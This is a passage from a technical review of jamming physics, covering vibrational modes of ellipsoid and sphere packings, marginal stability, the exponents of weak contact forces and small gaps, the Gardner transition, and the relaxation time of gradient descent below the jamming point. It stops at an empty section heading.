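Slightly elongated particles jam with fewer contacts than degrees of freedom, which splits their vibrational modes into three groups. In *Excitations of Ellipsoid Packings near Jamming* (2009), Zeravcic, Xu and colleagues simulated packings of 216 ellipsoids, each with three coordinates for its position and two for the direction of its axis. At φ_J they found exactly (10 − z)/2 zero modes per particle, and they fitted the contact number as z = 6 + 6.6√|α − 1|, where α is the aspect ratio. By this fit, a thousand ellipsoids that are 2% longer than they are wide would have z ≈ 6.9. Their 5,000 modes would include about 1,530 zero modes, 470 modes in which the particles mainly rotate, and 3,000 in which they mainly shift.

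The zero modes form a spike at ω = 0. A gap separates this spike from the band of rotations, and for nearly round particles a second gap separates the rotations from the shifts. The two bands merge once z reaches about 9, but the first gap remains. The band of shifts is the same plateau found in spheres. Its edge still depends only on how far z exceeds 6, even though the ellipsoids have far fewer contacts than the 10 required by Maxwell's count.

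Above φ_J the contact forces move the spike away from zero. *Constraints and vibrations in static packings of ellipsoidal particles* (2012) shows that the stiffness part of the Hessian keeps its zero modes over a wide range of compressions, so these directions owe their curvature entirely to the forces. Brito and colleagues estimate how the typical curvature in each band depends on the shape and the pressure:

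| Band | Modes per particle | Typical curvature | Example: α − 1 = 0.01, p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held by contact forces only | r − δz/2 | (α − 1)p | 10⁻⁸ |
| Rotations | δz/2 | (α − 1)² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Shifts | d | α − 1 | 10⁻² |

In this table, r is the number of angles per particle. In this table only, δz is the number of contacts per particle above 2d. The estimates leave out constant factors and hold when p is much smaller than α − 1. They agree with simulations of ellipses and of spheres with adjustable radii. In the example, energy in the lowest band takes about a million times as long to decay as energy in the highest. This ratio grows as 1/p as the packing approaches φ_J, and more than a quarter of all the modes are in the lowest band.

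For this band, the curvature describes the energy only at small displacements. Mailman, Schreck and colleagues (2008), in *Jamming in Systems Composed of Frictionless Ellipse-Shaped Particles*, pushed packings of 120 ellipses along their lowest modes. The energy rose as the square of the displacement up to a crossover, and as its fourth power beyond it. The crossover displacement scaled as the fourth root of the packing's energy. The single-contact formula for ellipses gives the same scaling, since the terms hcθ² and ½c²θ⁴ are equal when θ is proportional to √h, and the energy is proportional to h². Beyond the crossover, the displacement under gradient descent therefore decays slowly, as 1/√t. The decay becomes exponential only inside the crossover, a region that shrinks to nothing at φ_J.

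### Localised modes

Glasses that are not close to jamming also have soft modes other than sound waves, but far fewer. Simulations summarised by Pettinari, Lerner and Düring (2026) in *From non-universal spectra at the RS–RSB transition to the universal ω⁴ regime inside the glassy phase* have established that in each such mode a small, disordered group of particles moves strongly, and the motion of the surroundings decays as a power of the distance. The density of these modes grows with frequency ω as ω⁴, whatever the material, its preparation or the number of dimensions.

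Plateau modes spread through regions of the packing of size l*, and their density is constant in ω. Quasi-localised modes have D(ω) ∝ ω⁴, so the number below ω grows as ω⁵. Lowering ω tenfold therefore leaves only one in 100,000 of them below it, compared with one in ten on the plateau. Their density of curvatures goes as λ^(3/2), whereas that of plateau modes goes as λ^(−1/2).

To explain the exponent, Pettinari and colleagues use a model in which many small oscillators pull on one another at random. Each behaves as if it sat alone in an energy

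x⁴/24 + mx²/2 − Hx,

where the stiffness m and the force H vary from one oscillator to the next. The curvature at the minimum is λ = m + x²/2, so a soft oscillator needs m to be no larger than about λ and x to be no larger than about √λ. The force that holds the oscillator at x is H = mx + x³/6, which is then at most of order λ^(3/2). If m and H take values near zero with finite probability density, the share of oscillators with curvatures below λ is of order λ × λ^(3/2) = λ^(5/2). Its derivative is the λ^(3/2) law, which is the same as D(ω) ∝ ω⁴. A localised soft mode is rare because the stiffness and the force must both be small at once.

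Pettinari and colleagues show that at the edge of the phase with many minima, the exponent depends on the distribution of stiffnesses, while deep inside the phase it becomes 4 for every distribution. Some of the oscillators deep inside the phase have two wells, which guarantees a finite density at m = 0. The model explains how many such modes there are, but it has no spatial structure, so it doesn't explain the shape of the surrounding motion.

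These counts imply that, in large systems, a plateau reaching down to zero frequency slows gradient descent much more than localised modes alone. The softest of N modes has roughly the curvature below which one mode is expected. This curvature is of order N^(−2) for the plateau and N^(−2/5) for localised modes, which follow the ω⁴ law. Making a system a thousand times larger would therefore lower the softest curvature by a factor of a million with the plateau, but only by about 16 with localised modes alone.

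### Measurements in glass and in colloids

Neutron scattering shows an excess of low-frequency modes in real glasses. The neutrons exchange energy with the vibrations, and the distribution of their energy changes gives D(ω). Dividing D(ω) by the Debye ω² reveals a broad maximum, the boson peak, at around 10¹² oscillations per second. In silica glass, the excess changes with pressure in roughly the way Silbert and colleagues saw in their packings, and *Rigidity-based approach to the boson peak in amorphous solids* (Wyart, 2008) applies the same contact counting to silica. But the atoms in silica also attract one another, and nobody can bring the glass to its jamming point to see whether ω* goes to zero. And neutron scattering measures the number of modes at each frequency but doesn't show which atoms move.

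Colloids, which are particles about a micrometre across suspended in a liquid, come closer to the model. Heat makes them jiggle, and in equilibrium the mean squared displacement along a mode is k_BT/λ, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. The liquid's drag slows the jiggling but does not change its size. An experimenter can therefore film the particles, compute the correlations between their displacements, and invert the resulting matrix to obtain the Hessian. Chen and colleagues used this method in 2010 on a single layer of soft hydrogel beads, which swell as they cool, so that a small change of temperature changes the packing fraction. The layer's boson peak moved to higher frequencies when the beads were more compressed, as ω* does in the simulations. Franz and colleagues hope to reproduce this experiment and one other colloid experiment from theory.

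The method is least reliable for the softest modes, which fluctuate most slowly and so require a long film. The film also needs many more independent frames than there are modes. Heat limits the method too, because thermal motion opens and closes contacts. In *Dynamic criticality at the jamming transition*, Ikeda, Berthier and Biroli (2012) simulated soft spheres at low temperatures and found that thermal vibrations carry the signature of jamming. However, the temperature that separates the regimes of vibration shrinks as the square of the distance to φ_J, and the critical region is so narrow that even experiments designed to reach it had not done so. The evidence that the plateau extends down to ω = 0 therefore comes from simulations and theory.

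## Marginal stability and the distribution of contact forces

A packing whose soft modes reach down to almost zero curvature is barely stable. Physicists call a packing marginally stable when its margin of stability is as small as it can be, so that a tiny disturbance can set off a rearrangement. They test this margin in two ways. The linear test keeps the set of contacts fixed and checks whether any small displacement lowers the energy. The contact-change test follows a longer displacement, in which one contact opens and another closes, and detects instabilities that do not show up in the Hessian. Each test yields an inequality, and packings produced by fast compression or energy minimisation lie very close to equality in both.

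### How much pressure the contacts can carry

A straw under a growing load stays straight for a while and then buckles. *The jamming scenario* compares this with the effect of compression on soft modes, which lose curvature as the contact forces grow. At pressure p the lowest plateau modes have a curvature of at most A₁Δz² − A₂p. A stable packing has no negative curvatures, so it needs

Δz ≥ C₀√p,

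with C₀ = √(A₂/A₁). At zero pressure this is Maxwell's count, and at four times the pressure a packing needs twice as many extra contacts. According to *The jamming scenario*, the condition applies to every part of the packing larger than l*, the size below which a piece with free edges is floppy. Surplus contacts in one region therefore cannot make up for a shortage in another.

The excess Δz in simulated packings also grows as √p. This scaling alone would not make them marginal, because a packing with three times the excess it needs for stability at every pressure would show it too. In such a packing, the contact forces would lower the curvature λ* at the edge of the plateau by only a ninth, whereas the simulated packings have soft modes far below λ*.

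Wyart and colleagues explain how a packing reaches the bound. After a sudden quench from high temperature, the stiff modes relax first and roughly balance the forces on every particle. If the packing then has too few contacts for its pressure, some modes have negative curvature, and the packing buckles along them. Buckling creates contacts and lowers the pressure, which brings the packing closer to satisfying the inequality. Once no modes have negative curvature, nothing drives further motion, and the packing stops at the bound.

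This explanation works only for a packing that approaches the bound from the unstable side. Wyart and colleagues expect slower cooling to carry packings past the bound, because heat lets the particles keep rearranging after every mode has become stable.

Near-perfect crystals approach the bound from the stable side. In a compressed crystal of equal disks, each disk touches six others, so Δz is 2, far above the minimum. Zhang and colleagues gave the disks in such crystals slightly different sizes and then lowered the pressure. Δz at first stayed nearly constant, then fell roughly as p^0.83, faster than √p, and below a crossover pressure it followed the √p law. For diameters spread over 1% of the average, the crossover lay near p = 10⁻⁵ in their units. It scaled as the spread to the power 2.5 in two dimensions and 2 in three, so a spread ten times narrower lowers it about 300-fold in two dimensions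 and 100-fold in three. The crossover pressure stays above zero however narrow the spread. Marginal stability in this linear sense therefore requires irregular overlaps and gaps, but not an irregular arrangement of particles.

These crystals were also very hard to relax. Zhang and colleagues used a standard minimiser that adds inertia to gradient descent, and the time it needed seemed to diverge near φ_J. Even when it had reduced the leftover force on every particle below 10⁻³⁰, the system could still be at a saddle. The saddles came from particles with only two or three contacts, lying almost in a line or a plane. They escaped these saddles by nudging each such particle towards its nearest non-touching neighbour and swapping its size with that of another neighbour.

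### Opening the weakest contact

Wyart (2012), in *Stability at Random Close Packing*, examined what happens when the contacts change. He considered hard spheres, which cannot overlap, in a box whose walls press inwards with pressure p. The only energy is then p times the volume V, so a rearrangement that makes the packing denser lowers the energy. The packing has N contacts and is isostatic if the size of the box counts as an extra degree of freedom.

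1. Pick a contact that carries a force f and open it by a distance s while all the others stay closed. Only one zero mode appears, so this motion is unique. It usually moves particles throughout the packing by about s.

2. Work out the change in volume. Opening the contact pushes against the force f and makes the box expand, which costs an energy fs. Every other touching pair meanwhile slides sideways by about s. To stay in contact, the two spheres have to come closer along their original line of centres by about s²/2σ, by Pythagoras' theorem. There are N such pairs with an average force ⟨f⟩, so the total change is

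   p δV = fs − A N⟨f⟩s²/σ,

   where A is a constant of order one. The volume grows at first, but once s exceeds s* = fσ/(A N⟨f⟩) the packing is denser than it was.

3. Find the contact for which s* is smallest. Suppose the density of weak forces goes as f^θ. The share of contacts with a force below f is then proportional to f^(1+θ), and the weakest of N contacts carries about ⟨f⟩N^(−1/(1+θ)). Its s* is therefore of order σN^(−(2+θ)/(1+θ)).

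4. Find where the motion ends. It has to stop when two other particles touch. If the density of small gaps goes as h^(−γ), the smallest of about N gaps is of order σN^(−1/(1−γ)). Neighbouring particles move relative to each other by about s, so this gap closes when s has grown to about the same size.

5. Compare the two distances. The packing is stable if the gap closes before s reaches s*. For large N this requires 1/(1−γ) ≥ (2+θ)/(1+θ), which simplifies to

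   γ ≥ 1/(2+θ).

A larger γ means more pairs of spheres almost touch, and these pairs block the motion early. A larger θ means fewer weak contacts. In a packing of 1,000 spheres with N ≈ 3,000 and θ = 0.42, the weakest contact carries about 0.4% of the average force. Leaving out constant factors, opening it by about a millionth of a diameter is enough to reach a denser packing. With γ = 0.41, the smallest gap is also about a millionth of a diameter. With γ = 0.3, the gap would be nine times larger than the opening needed, and the packing would collapse into a denser one.

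Gradient descent cannot open such a contact, because the energy rises before it falls. By the formula in step 2, the barrier is fs*/4, which for the weakest contact in this example is about a billionth of the average force times the diameter. Descent therefore stops at barriers that a very slight push would overcome.

Wyart also worked out that if the inequality fails, the new contact forms late and carries a force much larger than the weakest ones in the packing. This changes the forces in all the other contacts by random amounts of similar size. Many weak forces would have to become negative, but spheres cannot pull on each other, so those contacts open as well. Each opening leads to new contacts and further force changes, and the rearrangement continues until the inequality holds. Something like this probably happens whenever a packing forms.

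### Contacts that buckle

The derivation assumes that opening a weak contact moves the whole packing, but Lerner, Düring and Wyart (2013) found in *Low-energy non-linear excitations in sphere packings* that this is not true of most of the weakest contacts. For example, a disk may sit between two neighbours that are almost exactly opposite each other, with a third neighbour holding it from the side. The two large forces nearly cancel, so the third is weak. Opening the third contact lets the disk pop through to the other side, and the rest of the packing hardly moves. Physicists call such a particle a buckler.

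Let b be the distance that faraway particles move when the contact opens by one unit. The force in the contact is then about b⟨f⟩. Only a few pairs near the buckler slide, so the factor N drops out of the volume formula and s* is about bσ. A gap elsewhere closes when bs reaches the size of the smallest gap, so the packing is stable if the smallest gap is less than about b²σ. If the density of small b goes as b^θ_ℓ, the smallest b is about N^(−1/(1+θ_ℓ)), and the condition becomes

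γ ≥ (1−θ_ℓ)/2.

Forces thus have two exponents, one for each kind of weak contact, and both are tied to the same γ:

| | Contacts that move the whole packing | Contacts that buckle locally |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of weak forces | θ | θ_ℓ |
| Stability condition | γ ≥ 1/(2+θ) | γ ≥ (1−θ_ℓ)/2 |
| Exponent measured by Lerner and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Exponent at equality if γ = 0.41269 | 0.42311 | 0.17462 |

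With the measured exponents, both conditions require γ to be at least 0.41. Lerner and colleagues measured 0.38, and they considered the difference to be within their numerical error. They also tested each contact in their simulated packings and found that, regardless of packing size, forcing open any of about two contacts per packing would have led to a denser packing. This number would fall to zero as N grows if the packings were far from instability, and it would grow with N if they were unstable.

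The two conditions are easy to confuse, partly because notation differs between papers. Lerner and colleagues write θ for the localised exponent, while most later work uses it for the extended one. Geiger and colleagues, for example, quote γ ≥ (1−θ)/2 alongside θ = 0.42311. Together these would require γ to be at least 0.29, so packings with γ = 0.41 would seem to be well inside the stable range.

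### Testing the exponents

The values γ = 0.41269 and θ = 0.42311 come from a separate calculation in *Fractal free energy landscapes in structural glasses*, where Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues (2014) solved the hard-sphere problem in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. This is a mean-field theory, because each sphere interacts with so many others that fluctuations from place to place no longer matter. The two values satisfy γ = 1/(2+θ) to within numerical precision, although the calculation does not start from the opening of a contact.

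It is less obvious that exponents calculated in infinite dimensions should apply to real spheres. Simulations in two or more dimensions had consistently given γ ≈ 0.4, but the reported exponents for weak forces ranged from 0 to 0.42. Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues (2014), in *Jamming Criticality Revealed by Removing Localized Buckling Excitations*, traced the scatter to bucklers. A buckler almost always has d + 1 contacts, the fewest that can hold a particle in place, so they separated the forces on particles with d + 1 contacts from all the others. In two, three and four dimensions, the two groups followed power laws with exponents consistent with 0.17462 and 0.42311, respectively.

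Bucklers are common among disks, so the combined distribution has an exponent close to 0.18 in two dimensions. They become exponentially rarer as the dimension increases, which is why they do not appear in the infinite-dimensional theory.

A stricter test is whether the distributions change with packing size as the theory predicts. In a finite packing, the power laws break off at very small forces and gaps, and the theory predicts where. Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues (2020), in *Finite-size effects in the microscopic critical properties of jammed configurations*, made packings of equal spheres in two ways, by decompressing soft spheres from above φ_J and by compressing hard spheres from below. Both methods gave the same curves. The force distributions followed the predicted law over at least three decades. The gap distributions depended strongly on system size, but after rescaling with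 the predicted γ they fell on one curve over almost seven decades. The match was worse for disks and improved only with a logarithmic correction that has one fitted parameter. Theory predicts such a correction in two dimensions, but not the value of the parameter.

Near-perfect crystals are the exception. For spheres on a crystal lattice with a 3% spread in size, Charbonneau and colleagues found that extended forces still follow the predicted law, but the gap exponent is about 0.33. That value violates both stability conditions, and they conclude that near-crystals belong to a different class. This conclusion is in tension with Zhang and colleagues' finding that near-crystals obey the √p law like any other packing, although that study measured contact numbers and stiffness rather than forces and gaps. Near-crystals may show the usual gap exponent only at gaps too small to measure in the simulated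 packings. Alternatively, the lattice may invalidate an assumption in the derivation, such as that particles move in unrelated directions when a contact opens.

Measuring the exponents in real grains requires the force at each contact, including the very weak ones. *Experimental observations of marginal criticality in granular materials* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements on disks of two sizes made from a photoelastic material, which shows bright patterns under stress when viewed in polarised light. In evenly compressed packings, the team found θ = 0.44 ± 0.02 and γ = 0.43 ± 0.03, close to the mean-field values. Simulated disks give θ = 0.42 only when bucklers are excluded, so how an experiment treats bucklers matters as much as its precision. The team then sheared the same disks back and forth at constant area. Near the point where the packing yields, both exponents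 changed substantially but still obeyed the stability relation, which therefore seems to hold more widely than the mean-field values.

### Avalanches and why the motion stops

A packing of hard spheres under a slowly growing sideways load does not move until the force in some contact falls to zero. Then the contact opens, and the packing jumps to a new arrangement and becomes rigid again. In simulations by Combe and Roux, which Wyart cites as evidence of marginal stability, the jumps had no typical size. The density of jumps of size x fell as x^(−1.46) over the range the simulations covered.

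Lerner and colleagues show how the opening of one contact can lead to the opening of another. When an extended weak contact opens, its replacement carries a similar force and changes the other forces by amounts of the same order. Another of the weakest contacts therefore has a finite chance of opening next. Bucklers respond much less to an outside load and rarely set off a jump, but when one does open, it changes nearly every force in the packing.

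*Marginal Stability in Structural, Spin and Electron Glasses* (Müller and Wyart, 2014) uses the same idea to explain why the dynamics ends at a marginal state. Its simplest example is a spin glass, a magnet whose spins (the small magnetic moments of its atoms) interact with random signs, so no arrangement satisfies every interaction. Each spin is subject to a local field h from the others and flips if that field points opposite to it. Spins in weak fields correspond to weak contacts.

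A shortage of weak fields implies large avalanches. If the density of weak fields h scales as h^θ, the weakest field among N spins is of order N^(−1/(1+θ)), so sweeping an external field over its full range triggers about N^(1/(1+θ)) events. These events must flip a finite fraction of the spins, so the average event has about N^(θ/(1+θ)) flips. For θ = 0 this size does not grow with N, while for θ = 1 a system of a million spins has about a thousand events of about a thousand flips each.

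An avalanche can be large and still end only if each flip destabilises, on average, almost exactly one more spin. If each flip destabilised many spins, the avalanche would never stop, and if it destabilised hardly any, nearly every event would be a single flip. When every spin interacts with every other, as in the standard mean-field model of a spin glass, the average equals one only when the stability condition holds as an equality.

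The same holds for hard spheres, because opening a contact in an isostatic packing changes forces throughout it. If the inequality for γ failed, avalanches would run through the whole packing, and if it held strictly, contacts would open one at a time. Müller and Wyart estimate that the average jump under a growing load is about N times larger than opening a single contact would produce, so only equality is consistent.

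For a quench, they give a shorter argument. A system that starts hot has many unstable excitations and lowers its energy by relaxing them. When it enters the region where these excitations are stable, it loses its main way of moving and freezes just beyond the boundary.

Disorder alone is not enough to make descent stop at the margin. In spin glasses whose spins affect only their neighbours, avalanches stay small and the system can settle well inside the stable region. Müller and Wyart also mention soft solids under shear, where weak spots are rarer than the stability condition requires. In sphere packings, stopping at the margin requires that a change at one contact affect all the others.

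### Basins within basins

The infinite-dimensional theory describes the whole landscape as well as the two exponents. It uses a method that physicists developed for spin glasses, which compares copies, or replicas, of the same system. If many copies of a simple glass settle independently, the final arrangements of any two are about equally far apart. In a more complicated glass, the copies fall into groups that contain smaller groups, so the distance depends on the pair. Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking, and they call it full replica symmetry breaking when the grouping continues down to ever smaller scales.

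Charbonneau and colleagues picture the landscape as terrain under water. In a liquid, the water is so high that a boat can go anywhere. As the liquid is compressed, the water falls and leaves separate lakes between high mountains, each a different glass. In the infinite-dimensional solution, each lake then breaks up at a definite pressure into a wetland of ponds, which break up into smaller ponds, whereas in the simple picture it only becomes shallower. This breakup is called the Gardner transition, after Elizabeth Gardner, who found it in spin-glass models in the 1980s. Every route to jamming in the infinite-dimensional theory crosses this transition, so every jammed packing lies in the wetland, where all the states are marginally stable.

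Simulations of how far a hard sphere can rattle just before jamming support this picture in low dimensions. If each sphere moved independently inside a fixed cage, its mean squared displacement would fall with pressure p as p^(−2). The theory predicts p^(−1.416), which means that the spheres move together over far larger distances at high pressure, and simulations in several dimensions agree closely. A calculation that leaves out the hierarchy of basins gives p^(−1), which is clearly wrong.

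Charbonneau and colleagues also started from one glass configuration at a chosen pressure, compressed copies of it independently until they had nearly jammed, and compared which pairs of spheres were pushing on each other. The copies agreed on more contacts as the starting pressure rose. A hierarchy of basins within basins would produce this trend, whereas if each basin had a single bottom, the contacts would be settled as soon as the glass formed. A smooth increase is not by itself evidence of a sharp transition, however.

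### The Gardner transition in three dimensions

Physicists still dispute whether the transition exists in three dimensions. Urbani (2024), in *Statistical physics of complex systems*, explains that in mean-field theory it belongs to the same class as the transition of a spin glass in a magnetic field. Whether that transition occurs outside mean-field theory has been argued over for decades. Urbani uses a spin-glass model, first introduced to explain the soft modes in glasses that are not sound waves, to suggest a new way the transition could come about.

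The sceptical case is that real rearrangements are local. *Aging, jamming, and the limits of stability of amorphous solids* (2017) argues that a three-dimensional glass relaxes through compact, irreversible events with finite barriers. These events have no counterpart in infinite dimensions, where all particles are equivalent. Under compression, the cage around a single particle can buckle and split one basin into two, and larger regions can buckle at higher pressures. On this view, cage buckling is the three-dimensional analogue of the Gardner transition, and a glass would still acquire basins within basins, but without a sharp transition.

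Agreement on the exponents does not settle the dispute, because they describe packings at φ_J, where there is no thermal motion. In their paper on bucklers, Charbonneau and colleagues warn that away from jamming, thermal fluctuations may destroy the marginal states and smooth out the transition. Even a transition in equilibrium would not guarantee marginal states in practice. Müller and Wyart cite spin glasses with few neighbours per spin, which theorists expect to have the full hierarchy in equilibrium but which show no large avalanches when driven.

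The near-crystals studied by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the critical behaviour at jamming does not depend on the physics of glasses. Mean-field theory, applied to three dimensions, predicts that equal spheres compressed from a glass can jam at packing fractions up to 0.684. Near-crystals jam at packing fractions approaching 0.74, the value for a perfect crystal, and still follow the √p law.

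Gradient descent has no thermal motion, so the behaviour at φ_J is what matters. Urbani notes that people rarely make packings with pure gradient descent, yet the critical exponents hardly depend on the algorithm. He concludes that even a complete solution of gradient descent would not explain why the exponents agree, and that a theory should start from marginal stability instead. However, the exponents describe the final packing, and two algorithms can take very different times to reach equally marginal packings.

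## Gradient descent in packings below jamming

Below φ_J, gradient descent takes longer the closer φ is to φ_J, and the time diverges at φ_J. The slowdown comes from the isolated mode, which is far softer than any mode on the plateau. The zero modes cannot cause it.

Let δz = 2d − z be the number of contacts missing per particle, excluding rattlers. The main unsettled question is how fast the relaxation time τ grows as δz shrinks.

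### Relaxing 3,000 spheres

Ikeda and colleagues ran gradient descent on 3,000 harmonic spheres in three dimensions, half of them 1.4 times as wide as the other half. Some runs started from random positions, with 1,000 starts at each packing fraction. For others, they sheared a suspension of the spheres until it flowed steadily, then stopped the shear suddenly and let the spheres relax. Every run continued until the energy per sphere fell below 10⁻¹⁸.

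When particles start at random positions at low density, the energy decays exponentially. Nearer φ_J, it first falls as 1/t and only later as exp(−t/τ). Cutting the energy by a factor of a million requires the elapsed time to grow a millionfold under the 1/t law. In the exponential stage it takes about 14τ, which is still long when τ is large.

Contacts break and form throughout the 1/t stage, and z falls. After a time of about τ, z hardly changes. The set of contacts is therefore fixed during the exponential stage, so each mode can be treated as a separate spring. The final packing still has contacts even below φ_J. Because the spheres have no inertia, each remaining overlap shrinks towards zero without crossing it, and the spheres end up just touching. The final z rises continuously to 6 as φ approaches φ_J.

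In runs that start from shear flow, the energy decays exponentially from the beginning, with no 1/t stage, and the contacts barely change. This suggests that the flow had already built nearly the same contact network as in the final packing.

### The isolated mode

With δz = 0.1, a final packing of 3,000 spheres has 9,000 modes, of which 150 are zero modes. Most of the others form the plateau. Each packing also has exactly one isolated mode, at a frequency ω_min between the two groups. Because ω_min varies from packing to packing, averaging over many packings spreads this mode into a broad hump.

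If the isolated mode is the last to relax, then

τ = 1/(2ω_min²).

Ikeda and colleagues measured τ from the decay of the energy and ω_min from the Hessian of the final packing. The two sides of the equation agreed for each individual packing, at every packing fraction and for both kinds of initial condition, without any fitted parameters. Some agreement was inevitable, because on a fixed set of contacts the softest mode that still holds energy always relaxes last. It is surprising, however, that one mode is so much softer than the rest.

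Ikeda and colleagues displaced a relaxed packing along each mode in turn. Along the isolated mode, the energy rose as ½ω_min²x² in one direction and stayed at zero in the other, where all the touching pairs separated at once. Along every other mode, the energy followed an ordinary parabola.

In the last stage of the descent, the only remaining displacement is along the isolated mode. Every contact still overlaps, so this mode must compress all the contacts together. If we list the change in length of every contact for each mode, the lists for any two modes are perpendicular, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to zero. The isolated mode's entries all have the same sign, so every other mode's list must contain both signs. Every other mode therefore closes some contacts while it opens others, whichever way the packing moves. The isolated mode is the softest motion that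 removes all the overlaps at once.

### How force balance produces the mode

In *Force balance controls the relaxation time of the gradient descent algorithm*, Hwang and Ikeda (2020) derived the curvature λ₁ = ω_min² of the isolated mode from the forces. They studied the perceptron, in which violated constraints correspond to contacts, but the derivation also applies to spheres.

1. Gradient descent lowers the energy at the rate dE/dt = −|∇E|². For a packing, |∇E|² is the sum of the squared net forces on the particles.

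2. In the final stage E decays as exp(−2λ₁t), so dE/dt = −2λ₁E.

3. Equating the two gives

   λ₁ = |∇E|² / (2E).

The curvature is thus the squared unbalanced force divided by twice the energy. Below φ_J, the force and the energy both approach zero as the descent ends, but this ratio settles at a positive value. Above φ_J, the descent ends with E > 0 and no net force on any particle, so the ratio is zero. If the ratio changes continuously with φ, it must fall to zero as φ approaches φ_J from below, and τ diverges.

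A row of disks is the simplest example of this effect. Two disks that overlap by h and touch nothing else have energy ½h², and a net force h acts on each, so λ₁ = 2h²/h² = 2 and τ = 0.25. In a long row with free ends, the pushes on each interior disk from its two neighbours nearly cancel. In *Relaxation times, rheology, and finite size effects*, Olsson (2021) calculated that a row of L disks relaxes with τ ≈ 0.05L², which is about 5 for ten disks and 50,000 for a thousand. If walls held the ends in place, the pushes would cancel exactly and the row would be jammed.

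Force balance also explains why only one mode leaves the plateau. The Marchenko–Pastur law, whose lower edge scales as δz², applies when the directions in which the contacts add curvature are unrelated. Near jamming, however, one combination of these directions, their sum weighted by the contact forces, is nearly zero, which produces the isolated mode. Hwang and Ikeda argue that the other combinations remain effectively random, and in their simulations the second-lowest curvature did scale as δz².

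Saitoh, Hatano and colleagues (2019), in *Stress relaxation above and below the jamming transition*, point out that networks made by cutting springs at random have a similar plateau to packings but no isolated mode. Random cutting does not arrange the springs to carry a nearly balanced load, whereas descent in a packing produces that arrangement by removing contacts selectively as the particles move apart. A shortage of contacts is therefore not enough to make descent this slow.

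### Two predictions for the exponent

Predicting how τ grows requires estimating the unbalanced force that remains in a packing with slightly too few contacts. There are two ways to estimate this force. Both start with an isostatic packing at φ_J, where the forces balance exactly, and remove its weakest contacts, since losing these disturbs the balance least. The relevant exponent for weak forces is θ = 0.423, which applies to contacts whose opening moves the whole packing.

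Hwang and Ikeda adapted an argument that Lerner and colleagues made for sheared spheres. They assume marginal stability. Because gradient descent is an infinitely fast quench, it should end in the least stable configuration that its number of contacts allows, which is the one with the smallest λ₁. Here δz is measured per degree of freedom.

1. Remove the weakest contacts, a share δz of the total. The strongest of them carries a force f*, where f*^(1+θ) is proportional to δz.

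2. Each removal leaves an unbalanced force of order f*. The directions are unrelated, so the squares add up, and |∇E|² is of order Nδz f*².

3. In units where the average force is one, the energy is of order N. Hence λ₁ ~ δz f*², which gives

   λ₁ ~ δz^β with β = (3+θ)/(1+θ) = 2.41.

Harukuni Ikeda (2020) rejected this value in *Note*. (He also co-authored the perceptron study. The Ikeda who led the simulations of 3,000 spheres is Atsushi Ikeda.) He objected to the second step, which uses the forces immediately after the contacts disappear. The formula for λ₁ holds only at the end of the descent, and by then the particles have moved and the imbalance has changed.

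1. Expand the packing until it loses exactly one contact, the weakest of about N. Its force is f ~ N^(−1/(1+θ)), and the two particles that it joined are now out of balance.

2. The isolated mode extends over the whole packing, so each particle moves by only about N^(−1/2) in it. The component of the imbalance along the mode is therefore about f N^(−1/2). Every other component decays much sooner.

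3. Only the surviving component counts, so λ₁ ~ f²/N², or N^(−(4+2θ)/(1+θ)).

4. One missing contact corresponds to δz ~ 1/N. If the power law holds down to this point, then

   β = (4+2θ)/(1+θ) = 3.41.

Leaving out the projection in step 2 gives f²/N instead, and the exponent is 2.41 again. The two predictions therefore differ by one power of δz. The disagreement is over whether the last unbalanced force is concentrated on the few particles that lost a contact or spread over the whole packing. For N = 3,000, this changes the estimate of τ by a factor of about 3,000, ignoring constants.

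The correction in step 2 is convincing because descent does redistribute the forces before the exponential stage begins. But the value 3.41 relies on three further assumptions: that the final decay depends on the contact number and not on the starting configuration, that one mode is much softer than the rest, and that this mode extends over the whole system. Later simulations have cast doubt on the first and third.

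### Measured exponents

Ikeda and colleagues found ω_min ∝ δz^1.6 for δz below 0.3, so τ ∝ δz^(−3.2). They note that including packings with larger δz would lower the exponent, and that data closer to jamming might raise it a little.

Nishikawa, Ikeda and Berthier (2021), in *Relaxation dynamics of non-Brownian spheres below jamming*, repeated the measurement in two, three, four and eight dimensions. They also simulated the Mari–Kurchan model, in which each pair of particles interacts as if one of them had been shifted by a random vector fixed for that pair. Two neighbours of a particle are then rarely neighbours of each other, and the model behaves like a mean-field theory. β was about 3.3 in this model and in three or more dimensions, and about 2.8 in two dimensions.

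In the Mari–Kurchan model, the exponent depends on the range of the fit. Nishikawa and colleagues found about 2.6 when more than 4% of the contacts were missing, close to the 2.55 that Hwang and Ikeda had measured in the perceptron. The exponent rose to 3.3 only when less than about 1% of the contacts were missing. A fit that stops too far from jamming can therefore seem to confirm the lower prediction.

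The table shows by what factor τ grows when δz shrinks.

| Source of the exponent | β | δz halved | δz cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the plateau | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| Prediction from the forces just after contacts disappear | 2.41 | 5 | 260 |
| Perceptron, Hwang and Ikeda | 2.55 | 6 | 350 |
| Disks, Nishikawa and colleagues | 2.8 | 7 | 630 |
| Spheres in three dimensions, Ikeda and colleagues | 3.2 | 9 | 1,600 |
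| Mari–Kurchan model, Nishikawa and colleagues | 3.3 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Prediction from an extended isolated mode | 3.41 | 11 | 2,600 |

Just below φ_J, δz is proportional to φ_J − φ, so halving the distance to jamming makes the descent up to ten times longer. If the plateau alone determined the descent time, the factor would be four. Near jamming, the isolated mode therefore matters far more than all the other soft modes together, at least for the last stage of the descent.

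The two-dimensional result remains a puzzle, because the static exponents of jamming are the same for disks and spheres. Harukuni Ikeda attributes the lower exponent in two dimensions to a logarithmic correction, which theory allows there. Multiplying λ₁ by |log δz|² makes the two-dimensional data fit an exponent of 3.41, while the three-dimensional data need no correction.

Hedström and Olsson (2024), in *Considerations on the relaxation time in shear-driven jamming*, object that the argument of the logarithm should be a ratio δz/δz₀, and that the fit sets δz₀ to 1 without giving a reason. They expect that fits with both δz₀ and the power of the logarithm left free would be acceptable over a wide range of β. The objection is sound, so the two-dimensional data cannot distinguish between the predictions. The agreement at 3.3 in three or more dimensions and in the mean-field model is better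 evidence for the higher prediction.

### Does τ have a limit in large systems?

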